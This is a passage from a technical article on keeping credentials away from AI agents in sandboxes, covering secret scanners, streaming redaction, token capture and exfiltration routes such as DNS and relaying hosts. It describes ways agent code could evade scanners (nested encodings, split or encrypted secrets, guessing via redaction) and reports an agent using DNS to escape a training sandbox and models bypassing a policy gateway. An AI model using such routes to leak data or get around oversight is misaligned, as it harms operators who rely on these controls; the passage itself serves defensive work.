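An agent also picks up secrets as it works. A developer who blogs as rentierdigital searched 5,904 saved files from Claude Code sessions and found roughly 600 credentials in 171 of them. Some credentials are created during a session. A service may return a session token when the agent logs in, and a cloud provider's command-line tool can create a new API key. The trusted side has no record of either unless it created the credential itself.

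The scanner should also look for placeholders in requests to the wrong host, because they show that something in the sandbox tried to send a credential there.

### Shape, randomness and exact values

Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix. GitHub uses `ghp_` for one type of token, and Stripe uses `sk_live_` for keys that can move real money. Pattern matching searches for these formats, normally with regular expressions, such as one that requires `ghp_` followed by 36 letters or digits. It can find a token that nobody registered, but not an ordinary password or a key without a prefix, like FRED's.

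A string can also be shaped like a secret without being one. About a third of the strings rentierdigital found were shaped like JSON Web Tokens, a common format for login tokens. Some of these were keys that the database service Supabase intends to be public.

For secrets without a recognisable shape, a scanner can measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

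```
H = −Σ p(c) · log2 p(c)
```

Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, and the sum runs over the different characters in the string. In the 8-character string "password", the letter s appears twice and the other six letters appear once each. The s contributes 2/8 × 2 = 0.5 bits and each other letter contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, so the total is 2.75 bits per character.

An example rule in pleno-dlp, a secret scanner written in Go, requires a string to have at least 3.5 bits of entropy per character. This excludes "password", but it also excludes every string of fewer than 12 characters, however random. A string of eight different characters, for example, has only 3 bits per character. The harmless name "authentication-service" has 3.54 and passes. Entropy is a poor test by itself, and the rule also requires a keyword and a regular expression match. kavach, a Rust package,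 uses entropy as a fallback for strings that no named pattern has caught.

Known-value matching searches for the exact secrets that the trusted side holds. According to Ghosh, Tracekit Box looks for each registered secret as plain text and in four encoded forms: percent-encoding (used in web addresses), JSON escaping, hexadecimal and base64. As with Git's passwords, the base64 form of a secret depends on what comes before it. A scanner can handle this by computing three versions, one for each position where the secret can start within a group of three bytes, and leaving out the characters at either end that depend on neighbouring text.

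This method works for a FRED key as well as for a GitHub token. A long random key is very unlikely to appear by chance, so false alarms are rare, though a registered password such as "admin" would cause many. With injection in place, agent code should never have the real key, so finding it in the agent's request means that the separation failed somewhere. Perhaps a file contained a copy, or a service returned the key in a reply.

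Exact-value matching only catches secrets that someone has already registered. A broker that creates short-lived tokens can register each one as it issues it. For other credentials that appear during a session, pattern matching is usually the only option, so the two methods work best together.

### Searching for many prefixes at once

A scanner with hundreds of rules would waste time running every regular expression over every request, because most requests contain nothing that could match. Scanners often search first for the fixed part of each rule, such as `ghp_`. pleno-dlp does this with the Aho-Corasick algorithm. SYNAPSEED's *Husk*, documentation for a small security tool, also describes searching for fixed strings before running regular expressions.

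The Aho-Corasick algorithm finds any number of fixed strings in one pass through the text. It first arranges the strings in a tree, where those with the same beginning share a branch. It then reads the text one character at a time, moving along a branch as long as the characters match. When the next character doesn't match, the search falls back to the longest run of characters just read that could still begin one of the strings.

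Suppose the scanner is looking for `AKIA`, the prefix of many AWS key IDs, and the text is `AKAKIA`. After A and K, it reads another A instead of an I. That A could begin a new match, so the scanner continues from there, reads K, I and A, and finds the prefix without rereading any text. Scanning time depends mainly on the length of the request and very little on the number of prefixes.

If an agent posts a comment that contains a GitHub token, the first pass finds `ghp_` at one position. The scanner then runs only the GitHub rule, and only at that position, which matches because 36 letters or digits follow the prefix. If the comment only explained that tokens start with `ghp_`, the rule would not match and the scanner would raise no alarm.

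A scanner has to check overlapping prefixes in a fixed order. Anthropic's keys start with `sk-ant-` and OpenAI's with `sk-`, so an Anthropic key matches both. aa_core's *scanner.rs*, the source code of another Rust scanner, puts `sk-ant-` first in its list so that the scanner doesn't label Anthropic keys as OpenAI keys.

The first pass doesn't help with a rule that has no fixed text, such as "64 hexadecimal digits", so that rule has to run on everything. Another approach is to compile all the regular expressions into one matcher. The documentation page *Secret / credential scanning* says that grith, a proxy that checks agents' tool calls, handles 1,617 patterns this way in a single pass.

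### IronClaw's leak detector

IronClaw combines an Aho-Corasick search with regular expressions and scans both requests and responses. IronClaw's *credential protection* documentation lists these patterns:

| Text that matches | Action |
|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic API key | Block |
| AWS access key ID | Block |
| GitHub token | Block |
| Stripe key | Block |
| "Bearer" followed by a token | Redact |
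| 64 hexadecimal digits | Warn |

Blocking rejects the whole request or response. Redaction replaces the secret with "[REDACTED]". Warning adds a log entry and lets the request continue. A warning makes sense for a string of 64 hexadecimal digits because SHA-256 hashes have the same form, and coding agents constantly handle such hashes in lists of package versions.

The AWS row matches the key ID, not the secret access key, which is a 40-character string with no prefix. Nothing in the published table would match the secret key if agent code sent it alone. But configuration files usually keep the two together, so the ID is still a useful sign that the secret is nearby.

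For each leak, IronClaw logs a preview with the first four and last four characters of the secret. The first four characters of an OpenAI key are always the same, so the log reveals only four characters of a long random string. Tracekit Box logs the secret's name, the destination and the reason for blocking, but no part of the secret itself. It can log a name because the operator gave each secret one. A pattern scanner has no name to record, so a preview helps the operator work out which key to revoke.

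IronClaw's documentation also mentions exact matching, but its published examples are all of secret formats, so it's unclear whether the detector compares requests with the secrets in IronClaw's own store. The drawback of adding this comparison is that every secret, or something derived from it, would have to be available for every request, whereas IronClaw now decrypts a secret only when a tool requests a host that the secret belongs to.

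### Scanning before or after injection

IronClaw checks the allowlist, scans the request, adds the credential and then sends the request. When the scan runs, the request contains only what the tool wrote, so a GitHub token in it is suspicious even in the Authorization header. (*wasm sandbox*, another page of IronClaw's documentation, shows only the scan of the response.)

If the scan ran after injection, every legitimate request to GitHub would contain a GitHub token, and the scanner would block them all. It would have to exempt the credential that the proxy had just added. The exemption needs to be narrow:

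- Skipping the whole Authorization header would let agent code send a different secret there.
- Skipping the key's value everywhere would let a second copy leave in the body.

Exempting a credential from scanning is safe only if the exemption covers one value in one position on one request. Tracekit Box follows this rule and blocks the real credential everywhere except where the proxy swaps it in.

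Scanning before the proxy injects the key is simpler, since the scan needs no exemption for that key. A later scan can catch the proxy's mistakes, such as putting the key in the wrong field. A proxy that builds its outgoing request from checked parts and writes the key into one header needs this later scan less, but known-value matching at that stage adds little overhead.

### How accurate the detectors are

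Secret scanners can be compared on precision, the share of alarms that are real secrets, and recall, the share of real secrets that the scanner finds. The most useful peer-reviewed comparison is still *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023), which tested nine tools on 818 public GitHub repositories from the SecretBench dataset. People had labelled 97,479 candidate strings in that dataset and judged 15,084 to be real secrets.

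A year later, *AssetHarvester* (2024) introduced a tool that finds credentials together with the assets they protect, and tested it on AssetBench, a benchmark built around databases. Some of the same tools appear in both comparisons:

| Benchmark | Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecretBench, 2023 | GitHub's secret scanner | 75% | 6% |
| SecretBench, 2023 | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| SecretBench, 2023 | TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
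| AssetBench, 2024 | AssetHarvester | 92% | 90% |
| AssetBench, 2024 | Gitleaks | 21% | 2% |
| AssetBench, 2024 | TruffleHog | 19% | 40% |

Gitleaks found 88% of the secrets in one benchmark and 2% in another. Database passwords rarely have a distinctive prefix, which probably explains much of the difference. A scanner's recall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of secret the test included.

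Both benchmarks favour particular tools. SecretBench's candidates came from a search with 761 regular expressions, so the dataset omits any secret that matched none of them, and tools aren't penalised for missing it. *AssetHarvester* reports that this search used Gitleaks and TruffleHog, which gives those two tools an advantage. AssetHarvester's own search rules came from a sample of AssetBench, so its 92% and 90% may not hold on other data.

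Basak and colleagues trace false alarms to overly general regular expressions and poor use of entropy. Random-looking text is hard to judge. In one category of SecretBench, fewer than 1% of the 66,690 random strings and identifiers, such as Git commit IDs, are real secrets.

They also counted a tool's report as correct if it was similar enough to the labelled secret. That is reasonable when a developer will look at the line anyway, but a proxy that redacts secrets must find exactly where each one starts and ends.

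The newest results are from Mishra's (2026) preprint, *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*. Mishra tested Gitleaks, TruffleHog and his or her own 43-rule scanner by generating credentials from the scanners' own rules and changing the text around them. Mishra's scanner detected at least 99.76% of the credentials in ten kinds of surrounding text, but only 52.33% when the credential ended in a hyphen.

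The cause was `\b`, a common piece of regular-expression syntax that requires a "word" character on one side and some other character on the other. Neither a hyphen nor the quotation mark that often follows a key is a word character, so `\b` finds no boundary between them. Two rules missed credentials ending in a hyphen completely, and three others matched a shortened version. Credentials in one common format never end in a hyphen, but about 1 in 64 do in another.

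Gitleaks had a different fault, which is that it accepts only certain characters after a credential. When other characters followed, it missed six of the nine credential types it could otherwise detect. TruffleHog did not have this problem but recognised the fewest types. Mishra does not rank the three tools, because the test had only ten shared credential types and none of the differences in recall was statistically significant.

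Mishra fixed the hyphen fault, but only after a first attempt that looked sensible broke two working rules. Anyone who edits a scanner's rules should rerun the whole test set, with secrets in many positions.

All three studies used source code. In an agent's outbound request, the same token might be in a web address, a form field or a string of JSON inside another. Whether a rule works can depend on the surrounding characters, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well a scanner would work on a proxy.

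### Why most alarms may be false

Real leaks are probably rare among an agent's requests, which makes even a good scanner's alarms hard to trust. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains a leak, and the scanner catches every leak but also flags 0.1% of harmless requests. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for every real leak. The rates in this example are invented, but they favor the scanner.

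In 100,000 requests, it raises one true alarm and about 100 false ones:

```
precision = 1 / (1 + 99,999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0099
```

Only about 1% of the alarms are real. If the scanner blocks whatever it flags, an agent that makes 1,000 requests a day will have one blocked by mistake on a typical day. People soon ignore a scanner with this many false alarms or switch it off. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could flag no more than one harmless request in 100,000.

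This is also why the 46% precision of Gitleaks on SecretBench doesn't carry over to a proxy. The repositories in that benchmark contained many secrets, and the same scanner is less precise when real secrets are rarer.

One way to reduce false alarms is to require a second sign of a leak, such as an unfamiliar destination. Suppose a scanner raises about 100 false alarms for each real leak, and only one in 100 false alarms involves an unfamiliar destination, while real leaks always do. Counting only alarms with unfamiliar destinations would then leave about one false alarm for each real leak. grith similarly combines several signs into a score. In its documented example, a request sends AWS's public sample key to a bare IP address. The key adds 5 points, the destination adds 3.5 and posting data adds 1. Other checks bring the total to 14.5, and grith denies the request. The drawback is that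 a leak to a familiar host, such as one posted in a public GitHub issue, gets a lower score.

Operators can also tell the scanner what to ignore. Bifrost's *Secrets Detection* documents a gateway that uses Gitleaks' rules to scan text going to and from language models. The gateway skips any detected secret that contains a word on the operator's list, such as "example" or "dummy". Bifrost warns that a broad entry can hide real leaks. Listing the full value of each known test key would be safer, since a real key could contain a listed word by chance.

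SonarSource's *Secrets scanning* explains that its scanner filters aggressively to avoid false alarms and skips some file types entirely, including Markdown and HTML. That may suit code review, but it would be a bad setting for an agent, whose notes and instructions are often Markdown files.

Known-value matching largely avoids the problem because it raises almost no false alarms. Most of its alarms are real even when leaks are very rare, so they can justify stronger action than a pattern match can.

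### What to do with a match

microsandbox argues that substitution is only one of the decisions a proxy has to make about a credential. Redaction is a further option for real secrets, and each action does a different kind of damage when the proxy gets it wrong.

| Action | Where it fits | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the real key | A placeholder in its permitted place, going to a bound host | The key reaches the wrong party |
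| Let the placeholder through | A session record going to a permitted service | The recipient may learn which credentials the sandbox has |
| Redact | Conversation text going to a model provider | Altered data that nobody notices |
| Block | A real secret, or a placeholder going to an unknown host | A failed task |
| Stop the sandbox | A strong sign of theft where the output matters | Lost work |

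Products differ in whether they redact a secret or block the request. zeptoclaw, another agent with a leak detector, redacts keys that start with `sk-`, while IronClaw blocks requests containing OpenAI keys. Redaction suits model calls, where OVHcloud's Pookie uses it. A password the agent has read stays in the conversation, as a printed placeholder does, so blocking would stop every later call to the model.

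Redaction is risky when the request changes something permanently. If an agent uploads a configuration file and the proxy replaces a string in it, the service stores a broken file and reports success. Blocking the request at least produces an error. Redacting a signed AWS request would normally invalidate the signature, so the proxy would have to sign the request again or refuse it.

microsandbox's example of when to stop the sandbox involves a software release. While the sandbox is building a package, an install script tries to send the npm token to an unknown host. The token is only a placeholder, so blocking the request would protect the real one. But the script has also had access to the files that the project is about to publish, and nobody can trust them any more. Stopping the sandbox and discarding its output is the sensible response.

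A pattern match alone seems too weak a reason to stop a request. The proxy can stop only those that carry a registered secret or a placeholder to a host with no use for it. Even then, the operator should check for an innocent cause, such as monitoring software that uploads environment variables.

### Why no list of encodings is complete

A scanner can look for a known secret in every encoding on its list, but no list can cover every encoding. Encodings can also be nested, for example when a program puts base64 text inside JSON and then puts the JSON in a web address. With Tracekit Box's four encodings applied up to three deep, one secret can have as many as 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 encoded forms. A scanner can instead decode whatever it recognises and scan the result, with limits on depth and size so that a malicious request can't overload it.

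Neither method covers every reversible transformation. Agent code can invent one, such as reordering a key's characters by a private rule that the recipient can reverse. A language model can also describe a key in words. To catch every such leak, the scanner would have to try an unlimited number of ways to decode the text.

Agent code can also defeat the search by splitting a secret across several requests, so that no single request contains enough of it to match. The proxy could keep recent requests and search them together, but this is unreliable because the agent code chooses the order of the pieces, what goes between them and how long to wait, and very short pieces often match harmless text.

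Secrets are even harder to detect when they're encrypted, because well-encrypted data looks like random bytes without the key, and the scanner has nothing to compare. Blocking everything that looks random would also stop compressed files and most images. Bifrost doesn't inspect images, so a screenshot of a password gets through even without encryption. A scanner on the proxy also can't read connections that the proxy doesn't decrypt.

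Outbound scanning is therefore best at catching accidental leaks and malware that doesn't disguise what it sends. Judging by rentierdigital's session files, accidents are common enough to make scanning worthwhile. Keeping the secret out of the sandbox and allowing few destinations gives stronger protection against code that hides what it sends.

The scanner's responses can also help such code evade it. A blocked request normally returns an error, as in IronClaw, so the code can tell that the scanner recognised that form of the secret and try another. The proxy can limit this by returning the same general error for every refusal, keeping the details in a log that the agent can't read, and pausing the sandbox after a few blocked attempts to send a registered secret.

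## Scanning responses before the agent reads them

A secret that the proxy keeps out of the sandbox can still get in through a response. If a service repeats the request's Authorization header in its response, which is called reflection, the agent can read the real token. The trusted side therefore has to check responses before the agent reads them, and how it should handle a secret depends on how the secret got into the response.

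### How secrets come back

Debugging endpoints can also return a key, like the echo services and error messages described earlier. According to Varlock, real APIs rarely return credentials, but operators should assume that an agent can recover any key sent to a host that returns them. Reflected keys are usually the easiest to find because the proxy has just sent them. wardn, another credential proxy for agents, searches each reply only for the credentials it added to the corresponding request.

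Such a narrow search misses keys in documents. A file in a private GitHub repository might contain the operator's Stripe key, and a proxy that checks GitHub's replies only for the GitHub token would let it through. Varlock's proxy has this limit too. Searching every reply for every registered secret would catch the Stripe key. IronClaw's second scan also looks for key formats. When it blocks a reply, IronClaw returns an error to the tool.

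Blocking the reply also keeps the agent from reading the rest of the document. Replacing only the key with a marker avoids that, but *SlotGuard* (2026), a paper on keeping private data out of agents' transcripts, warns that an agent may mistake a marker for a missing value or copy it into a command where it isn't valid. An agent that edits and saves a masked file would also overwrite the original key with the marker. The proxy can prevent this by refusing uploads that contain its markers.

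Login endpoints are harder to handle because the trusted side has no record of a token that the service has just issued. That token may be as useful to a thief as the credential used to obtain it. Jin and colleagues cover this case in CapSeal's first security goal, which is that the agent must get neither the secret nor a functional equivalent, such as a replayable session token.

### Capturing a newly issued token

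In a typical OAuth login, the client receives a short JSON document with an access token, its lifetime and often a refresh token for getting the next access token. If the proxy deleted the tokens, the client would have nothing to send with its next request, and the login would fail. The proxy can instead replace each token with a fresh placeholder:

1. The proxy recognises a reply from a token endpoint that the operator has listed and parses the JSON.
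2. It stores the real tokens outside the sandbox and generates a placeholder for each one.
3. It binds the access token to the service's API and the refresh token to the token endpoint, using hosts from the operator's configuration rather than from the reply.
4. It writes the placeholders into the JSON, leaves the lifetime unchanged and corrects the length of the reply.
5. When the client later sends a placeholder to the right host, the proxy replaces it with the real token.

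A refresh request normally carries the refresh token in its body, so a proxy that replaces placeholders only in headers can't complete step 5 for it. Docker's *Manage credentials* says custom secrets work only in headers, which would rule them out here, but another Docker page describes replacement anywhere in the request. The server may also issue a new refresh token with each refresh and cancel the old one, so the proxy has to capture every refresh reply as well as the first login.

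A client may also read the token itself. For example, JSON Web Tokens often contain an expiry time, and a client that looks for it would reject a random placeholder. A placeholder with the same structure and expiry time would work with some of these clients, but not with one that verifies the token's signature.

Docker avoids most of this by having the user sign in on the host, where its proxy also refreshes the token, and giving the sandbox only a stand-in. This works only if the provider uses the field name `refresh_token`. The `passthrough` setting turns the protection off and sends the real token response into the sandbox.

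The trusted side can also obtain tokens without any login inside the sandbox. nono-proxy, the proxy library of the nono sandbox, exchanges a client ID and secret for an access token and caches it. If a request arrives less than about 30 seconds before the token expires, nono-proxy renews the token. Cardwell's *Auth Proxy Injection for LLMs* describes a home-made sandbox for Claude that does something similar for Tesla's API. A script on the host uses a long-lived refresh token to get an access token that lasts about eight hours. If Tesla rejects a request with status 401, the proxy gets a new token and repeats the request, so the failure doesn't reach the agent.

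With these designs, no token reply enters the sandbox, so the proxy has nothing to capture. They seem better when the operator knows in advance which services the agent will use. Capture is still useful for software that has to do its own login.

Signed links, such as AWS's pre-signed URLs, raise a similar problem. Anyone who has the link can download the file until the link expires, but removing the signature breaks the download. The proxy can replace just the signature with a placeholder and restore it when the agent requests the same host and path. Leaving the rest of the address unchanged also fits *SlotGuard*'s advice to preserve the structure of web addresses.

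This is less useful for a download link than for a login token, because an agent that can download the file can pass on its contents. It is probably worth doing for links that allow uploads or stay valid for days.

### Redacting a reply as it arrives

Redaction is simplest when the proxy can hold the whole reply in memory. fnox limits replies to 10 MiB, and IronClaw's built-in web tool limits them to 5 MB, which are manageable sizes. But language models send their answers a few words at a time, and a proxy that waited for the end would take that benefit away. A proxy can redact a stream as follows:

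1. Before sending the request, it changes the Accept-Encoding header to ask for an uncompressed reply.
2. When the reply starts, it checks the status and headers, redacts any secrets in the headers, and refuses formats it can't check.
3. It searches the body as it arrives, holding back enough bytes to catch a secret split between two chunks.
4. It replaces each secret with a marker of the same length.
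5. At the end, it releases the remaining bytes and redacts any trailers, which are headers sent after the body.

For step 3, let L be the length of the longest secret, including its encoded forms. Holding back the last L − 1 bytes is enough, because any secret that started earlier would already have arrived in full. Suppose the only secret is `KEY7`, so L is 4 and the proxy holds back 3 bytes:

| New chunk | Text the proxy can search | Released to the agent | Held back |
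|---|---|---|---|
| `abcKE` | `abcKE` | `ab` | `cKE` |
| `Y7xyz` | `cKEY7xyz` | `c****` | `xyz` |
| End of reply | `xyz` | `xyz` | Nothing |

Encoded forms can make L much larger. A 40-character token takes up 120 characters if the service percent-encodes every character, and 240 if it writes each one as a JSON escape such as `\u0067`. Holding back 239 bytes would visibly delay a model's answer.

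The Aho-Corasick search described earlier avoids most of the delay. Its position in the tree shows how many of the latest characters could still be the start of a secret, so the proxy needs to hold back only those. In ordinary text, it usually holds back no more than one or two characters.

Providers often wrap each piece of a model's answer in its own JSON object, so a key that the model repeats may arrive in parts with JSON between them. Holding back more bytes doesn't bring the parts together, so the proxy has to extract the text from each object and search the joined text.

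Compression can hide a secret from the search. Varlock passes compressed replies to the agent without redacting them, along with replies larger than 2 MB. Agent code can ask for compression, so it can get a reply that the proxy won't check. Varlock acknowledges this and describes its redaction as "defense-in-depth, not a boundary".

Tracekit Box requests uncompressed replies from bound hosts, so the agent can't request compressed ones. A service can ignore that request, so the proxy must also be able to decompress a reply or refuse it. One of Tracekit Box's fuzz targets covers gzip and deflate, two common compression formats. A proxy that decompresses replies needs a size limit, because a small compressed file can expand enormously. If it forwards the decompressed text, it must also remove the headers that give the old format and length.

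The client uses the Content-Length header to determine how many bytes to read. If redaction changed the body's length without updating the header, the client would wait for missing bytes when the body was shorter and cut off the end when it was longer. Tracekit Box keeps the header correct by using markers of the same length as the text they replace. fnox and Varlock instead put back the placeholder, which the agent can use again, but the proxy then has to update the header unless the placeholder and the secret happen to have the same length.

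Ghosh also has Tracekit Box refuse partial replies from bound hosts. HTTP lets a client request a range of bytes, mainly to resume an interrupted download. A secret could be split across two ranges, so that neither reply contains enough of it to match. Refusing partial replies means that interrupted downloads have to start again.

Tracekit Box also refuses WebSockets, but a proxy can scan them. Cardwell wanted Claude to control Home Assistant, a home-automation system that takes its token in a WebSocket message rather than a header. His proxy reads those messages and removes the token if the server sends it back. He calls this basic protection for simple cases.

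### Three flaws in Tracekit Box's redactor

Fuzzing found three ways for a secret, or part of one, to get past Tracekit Box's redactor. Ghosh has fixed all of them.

HTTP status codes normally run from 100 to 599. In F2, when a reply had a status code below 100, the proxy passed on its body without redacting it. If a bound host had repeated the injected key in such a reply, the agent would have seen the key. Tracekit Box now returns a 502 error for such replies, which means that the proxy received a bad reply. Redacting every body by default is safest, because an unexpected status code then can't bypass redaction.

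F4 came from the marker, which could combine with the text next to it to form the secret again. Suppose the secret is `pass**` and the reply contains `passpass**`. Replacing the secret with six asterisks gives `pass******`, which starts with the secret. Ghosh's fix stops markers from taking part in a match. One way to do this is to make the marker from a character that doesn't appear in any registered secret or its encoded forms.

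B2 affected secrets that contain other secrets. If the operator has registered both `blue` and `blue-falcon-77`, and a chunk of the reply ends just after `blue`, a redactor might mask those four letters immediately. When `-falcon-77` arrives, the longer secret no longer matches, and the agent sees most of it. This can easily happen, since a database address often contains a password that the operator has also registered separately.

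A redactor can avoid B2 by searching the original text and marking every byte that belongs to any match. It should hold back each byte while a longer match could still include it, and insert the redaction markers last. In the example, it would hold back `blue` until the text that followed either completed the longer secret or ruled it out. Error messages and logs need the same care, and a later review of Tracekit Box fixed cases where they could show part of a nested secret.

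The fuzz target that found B2 is worth copying. It splits a reply at arbitrary points and checks that the output has the same length and contains none of the secrets in the forms the redactor is meant to cover. It found B2 only in a run after the original fuzzing campaign had ended, which is a good reason to keep such tests running. They now run every night in Tracekit Box's repository.

F2 and F4 are less serious than they sound because they arise only with unusual replies or unusual secrets. A malicious bound host wouldn't need either flaw, because it already has the key and could return it in a form that no redactor recognises. Redaction therefore mainly protects against careless services.

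### What an agent learns from a redaction

Redaction can itself reveal a secret. If agent code can choose some of the text in a reply, for example by saving a note and reading it back, it can use the note to test guesses at a secret. The proxy masks a correct guess and returns a wrong one unchanged.

Suppose the secret has N equally likely values and the proxy masks only complete matches. Each wrong guess rules out one value, so the code finds the secret within N guesses, and after about N/2 on average:

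| Secret | Possible values | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 10⁴ = 10,000 | About 5,000 |
| Random 128-bit key | 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

At a billion guesses a second, finding the key would take about 5 × 10²¹ years on average, while finding the PIN would take almost no time. The service that uses the PIN may lock the account after a few wrong attempts, but these guesses never reach its login check.

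Limiting the number of requests doesn't protect the PIN either, because one reply can contain many guesses. A list of all 10,000 possible PINs, one per line, is only 50,000 bytes, and the masked line shows which one is correct. Blocking the whole reply instead would reveal only whether the list contained the PIN, but the code could still find it in at most 14 steps by halving the list each time, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. An outbound scanner that blocks registered secrets reveals the same yes-or-no answer.

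Masking parts of a secret can make even a strong key guessable. For example, a proxy might mask any four consecutive digits of a 128-bit key, which has 32 hexadecimal digits, to catch shortened copies. There are only 16⁴ = 65,536 possible groups of four, so agent code could test them all, see which ones the proxy masked, and usually put them in order from their overlaps. A redactor should match complete values, or parts long enough to be impractical to guess on their own.

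Markers can reveal information about the values they hide. Cisco's *Redaction* describes markers for logs and HTTP replies that give the length of the hidden value and eight digits of its hash, which would let an operator see when two entries hide the same value. A reader who can compute that hash can test guesses at the value on their own machine. Cisco leaves the hash out for short values, which protects a PIN but not a long password made of common words. Computing the hash with a secret key that stays on the trusted side would protect both.

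wardn doesn't redact secrets of eight characters or fewer. It therefore never confirms a guess at a PIN, but it also lets the PIN through if a service repeats it. Neither choice is safe for such a short secret. A better approach is to use it only in a typed action with a fixed set of replies, such as "accepted" or "refused", so that no text from the service reaches the agent.

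## Routes out that the proxy does not see or cannot judge

A leak scanner can search only the traffic that reaches it in readable form. Data can bypass the egress proxy or pass through it inside an encrypted connection that the proxy relays without reading. Data can also leave in a readable request to a permitted host and still reach the wrong party. Credential injection keeps the real key off all these routes as long as the key stays out of the sandbox. It does not protect source code, customer records or a token that someone left in a file.

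### Name lookups and metadata addresses

DNS is easy to overlook because a program looks up a name before it opens a connection. A sandbox might block every connection except those to its proxy and still let programs look up any name. A lookup for a name under a domain normally reaches DNS servers chosen by the domain's owner, and the name includes any text the program put in front of the domain. The servers' answer can carry data back to the program. Blocking unknown DNS servers doesn't help much, since an ordinary resolver forwards the lookup to them.

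According to Ghosh, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an agent in one of its training sandboxes had used DNS to contact an outside chatbot, because the sandbox's network filter left that route open.

Tracekit Box's virtual machine has no network card, so the host makes its DNS lookups. A host that looked up every name on request would still pass the text in those names to the same DNS servers. The proxy therefore looks up a name that is off the allowlist only after the signing program and a person have both approved the connection. The person has two minutes to answer. Each box can have at most 16 requests waiting and can open at most 30 a minute, so agent code can't overwhelm the operator with requests.

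Wildcards in the allowlist leave a small opening. Tracekit Box looks up any name that matches one without asking a person, so the operator has to trust whoever runs DNS for the wildcard's domain. Tracekit Box doesn't accept wildcards for secrets.

A cloud metadata endpoint supplies credentials to programs at a local address, commonly 169.254.169.254. Client settings often exempt local addresses from the proxy. An operator can also put the endpoint on the allowlist, as Maiti's design does for the auditing agents. Tracekit Box refuses requests to the metadata addresses of several clouds even if they are on the allowlist. One of its 13 end-to-end checks tests that a request to 169.254.169.254 is refused. If a sandbox has its own network interface, the operator should block these addresses there and, where possible, give the machine no cloud identity, so that the endpoint has no credentials to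 supply.

Ghosh describes how the automatic check can miss a cloud machine's public address. On many cloud machines, the provider translates this address, so it doesn't appear on any of the machine's own interfaces. A box with permission to reach the address could connect back to services on its own host, unless the operator blocks the address by hand.

### Tools that never call the gateway

Some systems check an agent's tool calls instead of its network traffic. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes one such system, a gateway called aiAuthZ that runs on a separate machine. Users sign each message to the agent, and the gateway checks every tool call against the permissions of the user who sent the latest verified message. By default, the gateway only returns a verdict. The agent's runtime, the software that carries out tool calls, has to request that verdict and enforce it.

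Kodathala tried this with two runtimes whose own shell, file and web tools were still switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala gives three ways to close the gap, from weakest to strongest:

1. A conformance check scans the configuration files of common runtimes and fails if it finds built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's.
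2. A locked-down deployment puts the agent on an internal network whose only route out is the gateway, with none of the host's files available.
3. A credential broker keeps secrets on the gateway. The agent refers to each secret by name, and the gateway fills in the value after it has authorized the call.

That order makes sense for secrets but not for other data. With the broker alone, a built-in web tool could still upload private source code to any site that accepts anonymous uploads. The internal network would stop that, so an operator needs both. The conformance check is better than nothing, but it covers only the runtimes it was written to check and misses tools added after it runs.

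Kodathala's main results don't show how often an agent would go around the policy engine, because the experiment passed every dangerous call to it. Across eight attack scenarios, the 14 models that completed the full set refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call got through from any of the 15 models tested, but as Kodathala acknowledges, that follows directly from a policy that denies those tools to the caller.

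### Connections the proxy cannot read

On HTTPS connections that Tracekit Box doesn't decrypt, the proxy sees only the host, the port and the server name, so it can't scan the contents. Ghosh argues that the real key still can't leave on such a connection, because the virtual machine never had it.

| What agent code sends to an allowed host | If the proxy decrypts the connection | If it only relays the connection |
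|---|---|---|
| The real value of an injected key | Not in the sandbox to begin with | Not in the sandbox to begin with |
| A placeholder | The proxy can block it | It leaves, but is useless to the recipient |
| A token left in a file | A pattern match may catch it | It leaves |
| Source code or customer records | The proxy can read them but may have no rule against them | They leave |

The first row holds only while no reply brings the key into the sandbox. If a bound host stored the key and returned it in a form the redactor missed, agent code could send it out over any connection the proxy doesn't read.

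Connections that don't use TLS raise a similar problem, because the proxy has to approve a tunnel before it knows which protocol the client will use. Tracekit Box allows such connections only if the operator has listed the port along with the host, and records them simply as TCP connections.

Tracekit Box has an optional setting that decrypts traffic to every allowed HTTPS host so that the proxy can scan it. With this setting on, the proxy also refuses requests to unlisted hosts immediately instead of holding them for a person to review. But agent code can still encrypt data before sending it, so protecting source code ultimately depends on limiting where the agent can send it.

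### Permitted hosts that fetch on request

A legitimate service can also pass data to a third party. The public module proxy for the Go programming language downloads packages for its users from the host named in each package's path. If agent code requests a package under a third party's domain, the module proxy contacts that domain, and the path it requests can contain text from the workspace. The egress proxy receives only a request to a host on its allowlist. Services that preview links or import files from a web address can relay data in the same way.

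Ghosh says the only fix is a smaller allowlist, since Tracekit Box controls which hosts the agent may reach but not what it sends them. For packages, this needn't be very disruptive, because the operator can download the project's dependencies before the agent starts and then remove the module proxy from the list. An internal mirror would also work if it serves only approved packages and never fetches new ones on demand.

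Other hosts are harder to give up. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar says that an agent can't do open-ended research through a tight allowlist, and that every new integration adds maintenance. McKerchar would combine restrictions with monitoring, because restrictions miss unfamiliar routes and monitoring alone detects a leak too late. The suggested alerts cover large uploads and newly registered domains, so they would miss a short request to a well-known package proxy.

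McKerchar also suggests building the list automatically, by recording a hash of each secret alongside the name of the first service that receives it and raising an alarm if the secret later goes elsewhere. This saves work, but it assumes that the first use was legitimate. If an agent leaked a secret before using it properly, the thief's server would become the approved destination.

### Someone else's account at a permitted service

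An allowlist entry for GitHub admits requests from every GitHub account, including an attacker's. Pearl (2026), in *Thinking Outside The Box*, tested how this affects NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw inside OpenShell. Pearl works for Lasso, which sells protection for AI systems. OpenShell's policy is stricter than a plain list of hosts because it ties each domain to particular programs. For example, Git may contact GitHub while another program may not.

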